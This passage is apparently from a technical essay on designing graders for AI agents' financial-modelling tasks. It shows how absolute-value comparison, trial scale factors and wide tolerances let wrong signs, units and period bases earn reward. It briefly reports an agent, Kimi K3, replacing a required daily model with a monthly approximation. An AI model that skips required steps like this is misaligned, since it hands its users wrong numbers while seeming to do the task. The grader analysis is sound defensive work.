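and accepting an answer close to any of the three. inclusionAI includes the function in AReaL, its system for training language models by reinforcement learning. In a copy stored in August 2025, the percentage list is switched on by default, and the file's header credits four earlier projects (CRITIC, PRM800K, ToRA and DeepSeek-Math).

Financial question answering has the same ambiguity. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, 2022) tested having a language model answer questions by writing short programs, and released the code. The tests included three sets of questions about financial data. If revenue falls by 8.33%, a program that divides the change by the earlier revenue returns −0.0833, but the person who prepared the reference answer may well have written −8.33.

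For g = −8.33, the list contains −0.0833, −8.33 and −833. The first two can express the same growth rate. The third would mean that revenue fell by 833%, which is impossible if revenue can't drop below zero. An agent could reach it by converting the fraction to a percentage twice, and the grader would accept the result.

The list needs three values only because the program has no information about whether the reference is a fraction or a percentage. The author does know, so two values are enough. If the reference is −8.33 as a percentage, the only sensible alternative is −0.0833 as a fraction, and vice versa. The third value is always off by a factor of 100.

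A more serious problem for spreadsheets is that the function applies the list to every numerical answer, not only to percentages. For the loan instalment of $44,488.90, it would accept $444.89 and $4,448,890. In the energy example from Hayes, a modeller who makes only the common mistake of not converting pence to pounds gets revenue 100 times too large, which the function accepts. Yet it rejects an answer that follows the common convention of reporting in thousands if the reference is in millions, because 1,000 is not among the list's factors. Poeltl and colleagues accept the second form only for percentages, which keeps hundredfold errors in amounts of money from passing.

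The evidence that training code uses this list is suggestive but incomplete. A companion script from inclusionAI (2025) extracts the final answer from a model's output, returns zero if there is none, and otherwise scores it with math_equal. The script is in a training repository, but it could equally be used for evaluation, so it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on this score. This copy is also from August 2025, and the project may use different code in late 2026. Before using a mathematics library's comparison function for financial tasks, a designer should check its default setting and test it on a few answers that are wrong by a factor of 100.

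### One choice for the whole workbook

Even a grader with a careful list of acceptable values for each cell can accept errors, because the agent can follow a different convention in every cell. With ten cells in a row of costs and two acceptable signs in each, the grader accepts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs. If the agent must instead use one sign for costs throughout the workbook, the grader accepts only two patterns, all positive or all negative. The other 1,022 mix positive and negative costs within the row, so the cells no longer add up to the total cost.

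Suppose an agent stores the company's costs as −9.0 in the first year and 11.9 in the second. Each value is on its cell's variant list. The agent may also report the right profits by adding costs in one year and subtracting them in the next. But the cost row adds up to 2.9, when the company spent 20.9.

The two designs differ in what the grader asks. With separate lists, it asks for each cell whether some convention explains the value. With a choice for the whole workbook, it asks whether some convention explains all the values together. To apply the stricter test, the grader can proceed as follows:

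1. List the choices that a modeller can make, and combine them into complete conventions.
2. Under each complete convention, convert every reference answer, including those that stay the same.
3. Compare the agent's answers with each converted set, cell by cell.
4. Accept the workbook if at least one set matches in every cell.

For the company and the loan, four choices cover the differences between Workbooks A and B. Costs can be positive or negative. The profit statement can be in dollars, thousands or millions. The growth rate can be a fraction or a percentage number, and the instalment can have either sign. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 complete conventions. With s for the sign of costs (1 or −1), u for the number of units in a million dollars (1, 1,000 or 1,000,000), p for the form of the growth rate (1 or 100) and q for the sign of the instalment (1 or −1), the converted references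 are:

| Item | Reference from Workbook A | Converted reference | Under Workbook B's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year 2 | 11.0 | u × 11.0 | 11,000 |
| Costs, year 2 | 11.9 | s × u × 11.9 | −11,900 |
| Operating profit, year 2 | −0.9 | u × (−0.9) | −900 |
| Change in costs | 2.9 | s × u × 2.9 | −2,900 |
| Revenue growth | −0.0833 | p × (−0.0833) | −8.33 |
| Monthly loan instalment | 44,488.90 | q × 44,488.90 | −44,488.90 |

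Workbook B matches with s = −1, u = 1,000, p = 100 and q = −1, so the grader accepts it along with Workbook A. All three faulty workbooks fail. The wrong profits of 0.9 and 22.9 match no convention, and −900 would require u = 1,000, but the revenue in the same workbook requires u = 1. If the grader used the same choices but checked each figure against a separate list of accepted values, it would accept that −900. It would also accept 11,664 combinations of values for the eight figures compared earlier, instead of 24.

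This also resolves the change in costs. The grader accepts −2.9 if the workbook's costs are negative and rejects it if they are positive.

This also handles the payroll tax better, but not completely. If salaries are −1.0 and the tax is 0.3, the two outflows have opposite signs, so the workbook matches no convention and the grader rejects it even if the task doesn't ask for net cash. But if an agent enters both as positive numbers, then subtracts the salaries and adds the tax, its cost cells are consistent and the mistake shows only in net cash. The author therefore still has to ask for that figure.

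MBABench-2.0's accuracy check accepts either sign for each outflow, but a separate criterion, which a language-model judge assesses, requires one sign convention throughout the financial model. That criterion is in the highest of the benchmark's four importance levels. The pass rule allows one violation at this level, as long as it isn't in the accuracy check, partly because the judge can make mistakes. A workbook with mixed signs can therefore pass if it meets the other conditions. This leniency is modest for a benchmark, but a training designer who copied only the accuracy check would lose the consistency requirement altogether.

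### What counts as one convention

The workbook-wide test can be too strict. Under the FAST standard, the sign of costs changes from one type of sheet to another, so a grader that accepts only "all positive" or "all negative" would reject a workbook that follows the standard. Adding "positive on calculation sheets, negative on presentation sheets" as a third complete convention fixes this. Letting the sign vary freely from sheet to sheet would allow most of the patterns the test is meant to exclude.

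The loan instalment is a similar case. Excel's PMT function returns a negative number even if the modeller enters every other cost as positive, so the example above gives the instalment its own sign, q. Each independent sign doubles the number of complete conventions. The author should allow one only when modellers choose that sign separately in practice, and should group the remaining items so that they change sign together.

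The wording of a question may also override the workbook's convention. An agent that stores costs as −11.9 in its model can still answer "How much did the company spend?" with 11.9, because ordinary English states spending as a positive number. If a task puts its answers on a separate questions tab, the grader should apply the test to the rows of the model, or only to questions with similar wording.

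Some errors are consistent across the whole workbook. If an agent builds everything in thousands under headings labeled "$ million", every value matches with u = 1,000, and the grader accepts a workbook that overstates the company's figures a thousandfold. Comparing numbers can't catch this error, because the numbers are the same as in a workbook correctly labeled in thousands, so the grader would have to check the headings.

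A designer who wants to give partial credit can count the matching cells under each complete convention and use the highest count. An agent that miscalculates one of ten answers then gets 90% of the reward, whichever convention it chose. An agent that alternates signs in a row of ten costs gets 50%, whereas a separate list of accepted values for each cell would have given it full marks.

### Are the lists too costly, and never complete?

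Writing lists of accepted conventions takes expert time, and however long the experts work, they will miss some that competent modellers use. MBABench-2.0 took roughly 2,095 person-hours to develop without item-by-item lists, and writing one for every question in its 130-question task would probably add many more.

The author has less work if they describe choices rather than individual cells. The 24 complete conventions above come from four short rules, and a hundred more cost rows would need no new rule, only a note that each row is a cost. The author has to classify the items, which takes some care with items such as tax, but a program can do the conversions. The author can also reuse the rules in other tasks with the same kinds of items.

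Leaving out a valid convention is harder to avoid, but the author can add missing ones over time. The grader can save every rejected workbook whose mismatched answers differ from the reference only in sign or by a power of ten, and an expert can then read a sample of them. If a workbook is correct and follows a recognizable convention, the author adds that convention and reruns the grader on the stored answers. An author who prescribes one convention can similarly rewrite the task, but answers to the old wording don't show how agents respond to the new one.

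If experts review only rejected answers, though, the list of accepted conventions keeps growing, because they see the correct workbooks that the grader rejected but never the wrong ones it accepted. They should also read some of the accepted workbooks, especially those that matched a convention other than the reference's, since any false accept caused by the list must be among them.

Each extension also needs a test against known mistakes. The author can keep a small set of workbooks that contain these mistakes, such as the three wrong profits, the reversed payroll tax and the row with mixed signs, and run the grader on them whenever the list changes. If accepting a new convention makes one of these workbooks pass, the author has to narrow what the grader accepts or state in the task which convention to use.

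## What is lost when answers are compared by absolute value or rescaled?

Deciding item by item which other values to accept takes expert judgment. A designer can avoid that work by applying the same transformation to every number before the comparison. If the grader ignores minus signs and tries rescaling by a few powers of ten, every figure in Workbook B matches Workbook A, and nobody has to classify each figure as a cost or a profit.

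Comparing answers by absolute value or after rescaling is usually called normalization. Programmers also use that word for a much safer operation: reading a number correctly, whatever format the agent used.

### Reading a number and changing it

A loss of $900,000 can appear in an answer as (900,000), −$900,000, −900000.00 or −0.9 million. Form normalization converts all four to −900,000, which changes the notation but keeps the value. Value normalization changes the value itself, for example by taking its absolute value or by multiplying it by 1,000 to see whether it then matches the reference answer. Once −900,000 becomes 900,000, the grader can't distinguish a loss from a profit.

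*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from Databricks AI Research, describes a grader that normalizes form. Its 133 questions concern nearly a century of U.S. Treasury Bulletins, and almost all the answers are numbers. (The successor in Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro v2* uses Treasury accounts from 1793 to 2024.) The grader evens out differences in punctuation, mathematical symbols and common abbreviations, and then calculates the relative error of an answer a against the reference g:

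|a − g| ÷ |g| × 100%.

The formula takes absolute values after the subtraction, so the sign of the answer still counts. If the reference is 543 million, an answer of −543 million fails because it is off by 200%, and 543 thousand fails because it is off by 99.9%. Even 543.1 million fails, because the default setting allows no error. The description of the metric doesn't mention trying different scale factors. Of its two sample questions, one specifies billions of nominal dollars and the other gives no unit.

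Strictness about units makes sense for these documents. A page from 1941 gives customs duties in thousands of dollars, and a page from 1980 gives the public debt in millions. Models sometimes misaligned units even when they were given exactly the pages they needed. A grader that rescaled answers by factors of 1,000 to find a match would mark some of these errors as correct.

The tolerance can also let an answer pass when the method behind it is wrong. On one question about the federal debt ratio, models used another agency's figures and the wrong definition of debt but still came within about 0.5% of the reference. EvalScope's *OfficeQA* documents a version of the benchmark with scoring rules adapted from the official code. The default tolerance in that version is 1%, so that answer would pass.

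Form normalization can also lose information if the grader removes a meaningful symbol. Accounts use parentheses to mark negative numbers, so a program that strips them along with the commas turns a loss into a profit. Deleting the percent sign from 8.33% leaves 8.33 rather than the correct fraction, 0.0833. Many documents use a longer dash as the minus sign, and a program that recognizes only the keyboard hyphen and otherwise just looks for digits will read those negative numbers as positive.

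A reward function in Oumi, an open-source library for training language models, avoids that mistake by keeping the minus sign. In its strict mode, it looks for four hash signs followed by an optional minus sign, digits, commas and full stops, and then removes the commas. An amount in parentheses doesn't fit this pattern, so the function would find no answer. This hardly matters for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that the function scores, but if it were reused for financial answers, it would reject every loss written in parentheses, as in accounting notation.

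A grader that converts units must convert both the answer and the reference. EvalScope's sample question asks for U.S. defense spending in 1940 in millions of nominal dollars, and the reference is the bare number 2,602. If an agent answers "2,602 million" and the grader expands only the answer, to 2,602,000,000, it rejects a correct answer. Expanding the reference too requires its unit, so the author should store the unit with the number.

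NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building reward environments, warns that open-ended synonym replacement can silently cause answers with different meanings to match. It recommends checking for an exact match after light normalization, then comparing numbers with an explicit tolerance. Although the warning is about words, it applies equally to signs and scales.

Most workbook cells need no form normalization because they store plain numbers. The grader must normalize text that an agent has typed into a cell, such as "$0.9m loss". A program that extracts only the digits would read this loss as a profit, because the sign is expressed by the word "loss".

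### Which errors does an absolute value hide?

Two numbers have the same absolute value only if they are equal or opposite, so comparing |a| with |g| is the same as giving every item in the workbook the variant list {g, −g}. That list is reasonable for costs, but for profits it lets a common error pass.

The wrong profits from the running example show which errors these comparisons miss. The reference for the second year is −0.9, in millions. "Trial factors" means multiplying the answer by powers of ten, such as 1,000 and 0.001, and accepting it if any result matches the reference.

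| Answer | Strict comparison | Absolute values | Trial factors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, from subtracting revenue from costs | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 22.9, from adding costs to revenue | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| −900, in a row labelled "$ million" | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| −900, in a row labelled "$ thousand" (correct) | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |

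With both transformations, the grader no longer rejects the correct −900, but it also accepts two of the three errors. It still rejects 22.9 because a sign error in one part of a sum nearly always changes the absolute value of the total. If the total is x + y and an agent gets the sign of y wrong, the result is x − y, which has the same absolute value only if x or y is zero. Booking the payroll tax as an inflow therefore causes an error in net cash that the grader can still detect.

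Comparing absolute values misses errors that reverse the sign of the whole result. An 8.33% fall in revenue can be reported as 8.33% growth, a tax refund as a payment of the same size, and a cash shortfall as a surplus. In each case the agent gets only the direction wrong, but the direction is the main thing the reader wants to know. A lender who reads that the company made $0.9 million in its second year, when it lost that amount, has been misled by $1.8 million and, more importantly, about whether the company made money.

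A later figure may reveal the error. Profit over the two years is 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1, but an agent that builds on its wrong answer gets 3.0 + 0.9 = 3.9, which fails whether or not the grader compares signs. So the damage from absolute values depends on which questions the author asks. A workbook graded only on its final net figures has the least protection, because no later figure would reveal a reversed sign.

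When a question doesn't need a direction, its writer can ask for an absolute value. One sample question in OfficeQA Pro asks for "the absolute difference" between defense spending in two years. The reference is then positive, the wording makes clear that the agent should give a positive number, and the grader can compare signs as usual. For the company's profit, "By how much did profit change, as an absolute amount?" has the single answer 3.9, but a separate question would be needed to ask whether profit rose or fell.

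### What do seven scale factors accept?

*FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,008 questions, each about the quarterly reports of two companies. Models answer in several sentences of prose, so there is no answer cell to check. One metric extracts every number from the model's answer and the expert's, and counts how many match. Numbers match if they are within a relative tolerance of 0.01, so 3.965 matches 3.97.

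The metric also deals with scale, in a way that mixes form and value. It treats 3 million, 3,000 thousands and 3,000,000 as equal, which is form normalization, since the words supply the unit. In addition, it applies scale factors from the set

{1, 100, 1000, 1000000, 0.01, 0.001, 0.000001}.

The set contains the inverse of each factor, so it makes no difference whether the grader multiplies the answer or the reference. In general, k factors give each reference k acceptable values, each with its own tolerance around it. For second-year costs of $11.9 million, with 11.9 as the reference, the seven values are these:

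| Accepted value | Unit in which it would be correct | What it means in a row labelled "$ million" |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | $ million | $11.9 million |
| 1,190 | $10,000 | $1.19 billion |
| 11,900 | $ thousand | $11.9 billion |
| 11,900,000 | $ | $11.9 trillion |
| 0.119 | $100 million | $119,000 |
| 0.0119 | $ billion | $11,900 |
| 0.0000119 | $ trillion | $11.90 |

Someone modelling a company of this size would use dollars, thousands or millions. The other four values correspond to units that hardly anyone would choose here, and an agent is more likely to reach them by mistake. The factors of 100 and 0.01 are useful for percentages, but the metric doesn't restrict them to percentages. The percentage list in mathematics graders has the same weakness.

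The 1% tolerance also lets through errors that have nothing to do with units. Around 11.9 it accepts anything from 11.781 to 12.019. The company's first-year revenue was 12.0, so an agent that reports this figure passes even though it comes from the wrong line and the wrong year.

Long and colleagues describe no rule for signs. If a designer combined their factors with absolute values, the grader would accept 14 values for each reference. For the eight figures compared in Workbooks A and B, it would accept 14⁸, or about 1.5 billion, combinations. A grader that requires one recognized convention for the whole workbook would accept 24.

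Long and colleagues use the metric to compare models on prose, so it would be unfair to judge it as a reward for spreadsheets. In prose, an expert may write "$11.9 million" and a model "11,900" after a table in thousands, and strict matching would wrongly reject many numbers. GPT-4o, which had the highest numerical accuracy in their results, still had a precision of only 37.9%, so most of the numbers it gave matched nothing in the expert's answer. But they don't report how many matches depended on rescaling, or how many of those were wrong. They compared 50 ratings with those of human experts, but the 50 came from a language-model judge, not from this matching rule.

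### A minus sign removed from one side

Comparing by absolute value drops the sign from both the answer and the reference. A program that drops it from only one of them, usually by accident, gives worse results. The table shows what happens with the company's first-year profit of 3.0 and second-year loss of 0.9.

| The grader removes the sign from | Reference −0.9, answer −0.9 | Reference −0.9, answer 0.9 | Reference 3.0, answer 3.0 | Reference 3.0, answer −3.0 |
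|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| The answer only | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| The reference only | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Both | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

If the program removes the sign from the answer only, no answer can match a negative reference. If it removes the sign from the reference only, it rejects the right answer to every question about a loss and accepts the same number with the wrong sign. Removing both signs ends these false rejects, but the program then accepts answers with the wrong sign on every question.

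In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) found that the official evaluator for MultiHiertt sometimes mishandled negative signs, units and precision. MultiHiertt is a published benchmark of 10,440 questions about financial reports that combine text with several complex tables. Cho and Sun used it to study when an organization can release AI answers without human review, so they needed to know reliably which answers were right.

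In their example, the question asks for a sum of amounts labelled "Amortization of prior service cost (benefit)" in Arconic's 2016 annual report. The parentheses in the label tell the reader that a cost is positive and a benefit negative. The correct sum is

13 + 16 + 18 − 24 − 37 − 25 = −39,

in millions of dollars, and the reference is also −39. The evaluator's parser removed the minus sign from the model's answer, compared 39 with −39, and marked a correct answer wrong.

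Cho and Sun fixed this by making the grader keep the sign. Removing the sign from the reference as well would have let the correct −39 pass, but it would also have accepted 39, which turns a net benefit into a net cost. Their updated version also allows unit conversions that the financial context supports, and sets the precision by the type of quantity unless the question specifies it. Counts must be exact, amounts of money must be right to the nearest whole unit requested, per-share amounts to two decimals and percentages to one. Other calculated quantities need two significant digits.

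They then used GPT-6.1 Sol to check the results against the original financial reports, and a researcher decided the cases that remained ambiguous. The data consisted of 84,950 answers, from ten successive attempts at each of 8,495 questions.

| Stage | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Updated grader | 25,117 | 59,833 |
| After the review | 70,202 | 14,748 |

The review changed 45,275 answers from incorrect to correct and 190 from correct to incorrect. The updated grader had rejected 64% of the answers that Cho and Sun finally counted as correct, while under 1% of those it had accepted were wrong. With ten attempts per question, the 45,275 answers must come from at least 4,528 questions, more than half of the total, so the changes weren't confined to a few questions.

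These figures don't show that false rejects are the real problem or that graders should be far more lenient about signs and scales. The grader that made these errors already kept minus signs and allowed some unit conversions, so the corrections don't include errors caused by the original parser dropping signs. Cho and Sun also give no breakdown by cause. The review allowed alternative interpretations that the documents supported, and it found mistakes in the benchmark's reference answers.

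One such mistake concerns Citigroup's pension costs. The reference is −252, because whoever wrote it added only three components:

23 + 674 − 949 = −252.

The question required two more, a benefit of 2 and a loss of 56, which bring the result to −198 and match the total in Citigroup's report. The grader rejected a model's correct answer of −198. Neither taking absolute values nor rescaling by a power of ten would make −198 match −252. If a designer had responded by loosening the comparison, the grader would still have rejected the correct answer and would also have accepted wrong answers that it previously rejected.

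The corrected labels may also count some wrong answers as correct, because they depend heavily on GPT-6.1 Sol. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, that model passed many wrong answers when it judged without the intended reading of the question. Cho and Sun's review used the source documents and had a researcher for the ambiguous cases, so its error rate is probably lower, but they don't report one.

The 190 false accepts came from a grader that respected signs, so they don't show how many wrong answers would pass if the same grader compared absolute values. Neither Cho and Sun nor Long and colleagues measured this. A designer could find out with little effort by running both versions on stored answers and reading the ones that only the absolute-value version accepts.

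### When is it safe to ignore a sign or a scale?

Ignoring a sign loses nothing if its meaning is already clear from the row's label. A headcount, a price per share or the number of loan instalments can only be positive. The same is true of the amount of an ordinary expense, once the reader knows it is an expense. A grader that takes absolute values only for such items accepts the same answers as a list that includes both signs, and the author has less to write.

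The quantity must keep the same direction under all inputs, not just in the reference answer. Interest on the loan qualifies, because the borrower always pays it. Net interest and tax can go either way, so an author who looks only at a reference workbook where the company pays them could easily put them in the wrong group. Cells that depend on the sign, such as profit and net cash, still need a strict comparison.

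Rescaling is safe if the grader determines the unit before it checks the number. Two of the workbooks in the running example contain −900 as the second-year profit. In Workbook B the header is "$ thousand", so the grader divides by 1,000 and gets −0.9, which is correct. In the faulty workbook the label is "$ million", so the grader leaves −900 as it is and rejects it. A grader that uses trial factors accepts both because it can choose whichever unit makes the answer right. In Workbook B, the grader uses only the factor that the agent declared. Cho and Sun's condition that the context must support a conversion follows a similar principle, although it leaves more to interpretation than a column header does.

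For some quantities, a grader can infer the scale from the possible range, without a label. A market share can't exceed 100%, so a stored 25 can only mean 25%, and the grader can treat it as 0.25. But a small value such as 0.5 could mean 50% or 0.5%, so the grader needs the label or the cell's number format to decide.

Value normalization is also useful when it doesn't affect the reward. A grader can first compare strictly, then check whether each rejected answer matches the reference in absolute value or after rescaling by a power of ten. If it does, the grader records "differs in sign" or "differs in scale" and still gives no reward. These records would have been valuable for MultiHiertt, where it is unknown how many of the 45,275 corrections involved a convention. They would separate those corrections from cases like Citigroup's −198, where the author has to correct the reference answer.

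## Can period conventions be handled like signs and units?

A grader can convert 11.9 to −11.9, or millions to thousands, without knowing what the figure measures, because the multiplier (−1 or 1,000) is the same in every workbook. A few period conventions are as simple. For example, a level rent of $10,000 a month is always $120,000 a year. But most change the calculation itself, and the ratio between the results under two conventions depends on the interest rate, the dates or the cash flows. To accept a second period basis, a grader usually has to recalculate the reference answer.

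### Two readings of a 12% loan

The $2,000,000 loan has a nominal annual rate of 12%, which means that the lender charges 12% ÷ 12 = 1% a month. An effective annual rate of 12% would be a different thing. It already includes the interest that builds up on earlier interest, so the monthly rate is the one that compounds to 12% over twelve months:

1.12^(1/12) − 1 = 0.9489%.

At that rate the instalment is $43,871.39 instead of $44,488.90, a difference of 1.39%.

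The instalment also depends on payment timing. If the borrower pays at the start of each month, every payment arrives a month sooner and the instalment falls by 0.99%, to 44,488.90 ÷ 1.01 = $44,048.41. Excel's PMT function sets this timing with one optional argument.

Neither percentage carries over to other loans of $2,000,000:

| Loan | Nominal rate, paid at month end | Same rate read as effective | Nominal rate, paid at month start |
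|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, 60 months | $38,666 | $38,518 (−0.38%) | $38,473 (−0.50%) |
| 12%, 60 months | $44,489 | $43,871 (−1.39%) | $44,048 (−0.99%) |
| 12%, 300 months | $21,064 | $20,164 (−4.28%) | $20,856 (−0.99%) |

Paying at the start of each period changes the answer by a factor that depends only on the interest rate, while reading the rate as an effective annual rate changes it by a factor that also depends on the length of the loan. A designer who added 1/1.01 to a grader's list of scale factors would cover start-of-period payments only for loans at 12%.

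Even within one loan, the choice of reading changes different figures by different percentages. The instalment is 1.4% lower under the effective reading than under the nominal one, but total interest (60 instalments less the $2,000,000 borrowed) is 5.5% lower, at $632,284 instead of $669,334.

### Which date does a value belong to?

Discounting converts future cash into today's money, so the modeller has to assume when the cash arrives. Under year-end discounting, each year's cash is treated as arriving on the last day of the year, and under mid-year discounting, halfway through. At an annual discount rate r, moving a cash flow half a year closer multiplies its present value by √(1 + r), an increase of about 4.9% when r is 10%.

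That factor applies to the whole valuation only if every cash flow moves. Suppose a business pays its owner $1.0 million a year for five years, and the owner sells it for $10.0 million at the end of the fifth year. With year-end discounting at 10%, the payments are worth $3.79 million and the sale $6.21 million, for a total of $10.0 million. With mid-year discounting, the payments are worth $3.98 million, but the sale is still worth $6.21 million because its date hasn't changed. The total rises to $10.19 million, an increase of 1.9% rather than 4.9%.

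The valuation date is a separate choice. MBABench-2.0's 130-question task asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027. Poeltl and colleagues write that Excel's NPV function implicitly values the cash flows as of 31 December 2026, so a modeller can easily stop at its result and leave out 201 days of growth in value. They note that skipping a step like this still produces a reasonable-looking number.

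They don't give the discount rate for this example, but the $10.0 million business shows the size of the error. Suppose its first annual payment falls on 31 December 2027. At 10%, its value on 20 July 2027 is

10.0 × 1.1^(201/365) = $10.54 million,

so the unadjusted answer is 5.1% too low. At a discount rate of 9%, the same omission would make an answer 4.6% too low. If the business also paid out cash between the two dates, the author would have to remove that cash from the later value, and the ratio would depend on the amount.

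### Days, quarters and years

The exponent 201/365 contains another choice, the day-count convention, which determines what fraction of a year a period represents. Act/365 divides the actual number of days by 365, and act/360 divides it by 360. Under 30/360, every month has 30 days and every year 360. On an unchanged balance of $2,000,000 at 12%, they give these amounts of interest:

| Day count | 31-day month | February, 28 days | Full year, 365 days |
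|---|---|---|---|
| Act/365 | $20,383.56 | $18,410.96 | $240,000 |
| Act/360 | $20,666.67 | $18,666.67 | $243,333 |
| 30/360 | $20,000.00 | $20,000.00 | $240,000 |

The first two rows differ by a fixed factor, 365/360, but only for simple interest like this. A loan instalment or a present value based on the same rates doesn't change in that proportion. No fixed factor converts act/365 to 30/360, which gives 1.9% less interest in a 31-day month, 8.6% more in February and the same over the full year.

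A grader that checks only annual totals can miss errors that cancel over a year. Poeltl and colleagues give a parallel example with a cost of $100 a day. It should total $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the yearly $36,500 evenly gets $3,041.67 for both months, even though its annual total is correct. In one attempt at the same task, Kimi K3 replaced the required daily model with a monthly approximation over 120 months.

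The start and end of the year can differ as well. Suppose the company in the running example earned $6.0 million of revenue in the first half of year 1 and $5.6 million in the first half of year 2. An analyst looking back from the middle of year 2 can use the last full year, with revenue of $12.0 million, or the trailing twelve months:

12.0 − 6.0 + 5.6 = $11.6 million.

If the company's fiscal year ran from July to June instead of following the calendar, $11.6 million would also be its revenue for the fiscal year just ended. Trailing and calendar-year revenue differ by only about 3%, but the same change of period can affect profit much more. If first-half profit was $1.5 million in year 1 and $0.1 million in year 2, trailing profit is 3.0 − 1.5 + 0.1 = $1.6 million, just over half the $3.0 million for the last full calendar year.

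### What a tolerance accepts by accident

Many differences between period bases are only a few percent, so a designer who sets a tolerance for rounding may accept them unintentionally.

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about synthetic private equity portfolios. The models receive each spreadsheet as text and answer in words rather than building a workbook. The grader first looks for a clearly stated number within 2.5% of the reference. If that doesn't settle the grade with enough confidence, it compares again with a 5% tolerance, which Ravnik and colleagues call their primary tolerance. A language model grades the answers that neither rule can settle.

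Ravnik and colleagues chose the 5% tolerance because of rounding. The reference values have one or two decimals, or are whole millions, and models often reproduce a value at another precision, such as 12.34 for 12.3. These differ by only 0.3%, far less than the rule allows. The full 5% is useful for small multiples, because a value just below 1.05 rounds to 1.0, a difference of almost 5%. Rounding doesn't justify a 5% gap for a present value in the millions, and the paper itself warns that an error of that size in a valuation metric could misrepresent millions in investment decisions.

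In their benchmark, the risk from period conventions is probably small. Most of the questions involve looking up, counting, averaging or sorting values already in the spreadsheet, and none of the sixteen question types requires discounting. The risk arises if a designer copies the 5% tolerance into a grader for valuation models. The grader would then accept mid-year discounting in place of year-end discounting at any discount rate below 10.25%, because √(1 + r) is below 1.05 at those rates.

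A tolerance of 1% is safer but still accepts some wrong bases. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language-model agents write scoring rubrics for financial research questions. Three analysts compared its rubrics with experts' rubrics on 45 questions. One found the 1% tolerance too wide on three questions, where it "can accept an incorrect 365-day basis" for a fiscal year. Another counted the tolerance bands in the system's favour because the expert rubrics often had none.

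One of the three questions is about how many days Home Depot and Lowe's hold their inventory. The usual formula divides inventory by the annual cost of goods sold and multiplies by the number of days in the year. Large U.S. retailers often have fiscal years of 52 or 53 weeks (364 or 371 days). An agent that uses 365 gets a result that is 0.27% too high in a 52-week year and 1.6% too low in a 53-week year. The 1% tolerance accepts the first result and rejects the second, although the agent made the same mistake in both. An error of 0.27% hardly matters when comparing two retailers, so the objection is mainly that the tolerance rewards a wrong method.

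MBABench-2.0 allows a difference of one part in a million beyond rounding, which excludes all of these. The table below shows each mistake's gap from the reference answer. Each mistake departs from a basis stated in the task.

| Mistake | Gap | 5% | 1% | One part in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan payments at month start, not month end | 0.99% | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Nominal 12% read as effective | 1.39% | Accept | Reject | Reject |
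| Mid-year, not year-end, discounting at 10%, all cash flows | 4.88% | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Value dated 201 days early, at 9% | 4.63% | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Revenue of the last full year, not the trailing twelve months | 3.45% | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 365 days used for a 364-day year | 0.27% | Accept | Accept | Reject |

In the first row, the wrong instalment passes by only about four dollars, because the 1% band around $44,488.90 extends down to $44,044.01. If the nominal rate were 12.5%, the gap would be 1.03% and the grader would reject the same mistake. An agent's reward for ignoring the payment date would therefore depend on the interest rate the author happened to choose.

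Strictness has two weaknesses. The first is coarse rounding. MBABench-2.0's accuracy check also accepts a difference of one unit in the last decimal place when both values are rounded. If a question asked for the loan's monthly rate as a percentage with one decimal place, the reference would be 1.0 and the effective reading would give 0.9, which the grader would accept. With two decimal places, the values would be 1.00 and 0.95, and the grader would reject the effective reading.

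A strict grader also rejects harmless choices that the task didn't settle. If a modeller divides the 201 days by 365.25 to allow for leap years, the $10.54 million value changes by about $380, or 36 parts in a million, which is enough to fail. The actual/365 rule in MBABench-2.0's house standards avoids this particular dispute.

### Recalculating the reference

If the task leaves the basis open, widening the tolerance is the wrong remedy, because it treats an error of the right size like a legitimate choice. The author can instead store the reference answer as a calculation f with its inputs x, and run it once for each accepted basis b. The variant list for the item is then

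V = {f(x, b) for every accepted basis b}.

For signs and units, f(x, b) is just the reference times a constant.

Suppose a task specified only "a $2,000,000 loan at 12%, repaid in 60 equal monthly instalments". The annual rate could be nominal or effective, and the payments could fall at the start or end of each month. If the loan might be Canadian, the rate has a third reading, because Canadian lenders customarily quote mortgage rates as nominal rates compounded twice a year. The monthly rate is then 1.06^(1/6) − 1 = 0.9759%.

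| Meaning of 12% | Paid at month end | Paid at month start |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, compounded monthly | $44,488.90 | $44,048.41 |
| Nominal, compounded half-yearly | $44,196.91 | $43,769.77 |
| Effective annual rate | $43,871.39 | $43,459.02 |

An author doesn't need to accept all six. The half-yearly row belongs on the list only if the context makes a Canadian loan plausible, and a lender's standard terms might rule out others.

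The tolerance has to shrink as the list of accepted values grows. With 1% around each of the six values, the bands merge, and the grader accepts every number from about $43,024 to $44,934. An agent that mistakenly spreads the loan over 61 payments instead of 60 gets $43,956 and passes, although no convention changes the number of payments from 60 to 61. Poeltl and colleagues report a similar error, in which an agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46. With a tolerance of one part in a million, the grader would accept only six bands, each about nine cents wide, and reject $43,956.

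The figures for one loan must also agree with each other. An agent that reports an instalment of $44,488.90 and total interest of $632,284 has taken the first from the nominal reading and the second from the effective one. Each value would be on its own variant list, but 60 such instalments include $669,334 of interest. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, when the evidence supports several conventions, each keeps its own accepted value, and an answer can follow any one of them but can't mix them.

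A grader might require one sign convention for costs throughout a workbook, but requiring one period basis would be too strict. A bond can accrue interest on 30/360 while the valuation around it uses act/365, and both are right. Under the house standards in MBABench-2.0, each instrument accrues on its own stated basis, which the modeller records beside the input. The grader should therefore check consistency within each loan or bond, and the author has to tell it which cells belong to which one.

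### When the task has already chosen

Recalculating under several bases is appropriate only when the task leaves the basis open. The running example specifies a nominal 12% rate and end-of-month payments, so only $44,488.90 is correct. The other five values in the table are errors, even though each would be correct if the task had specified a different basis.

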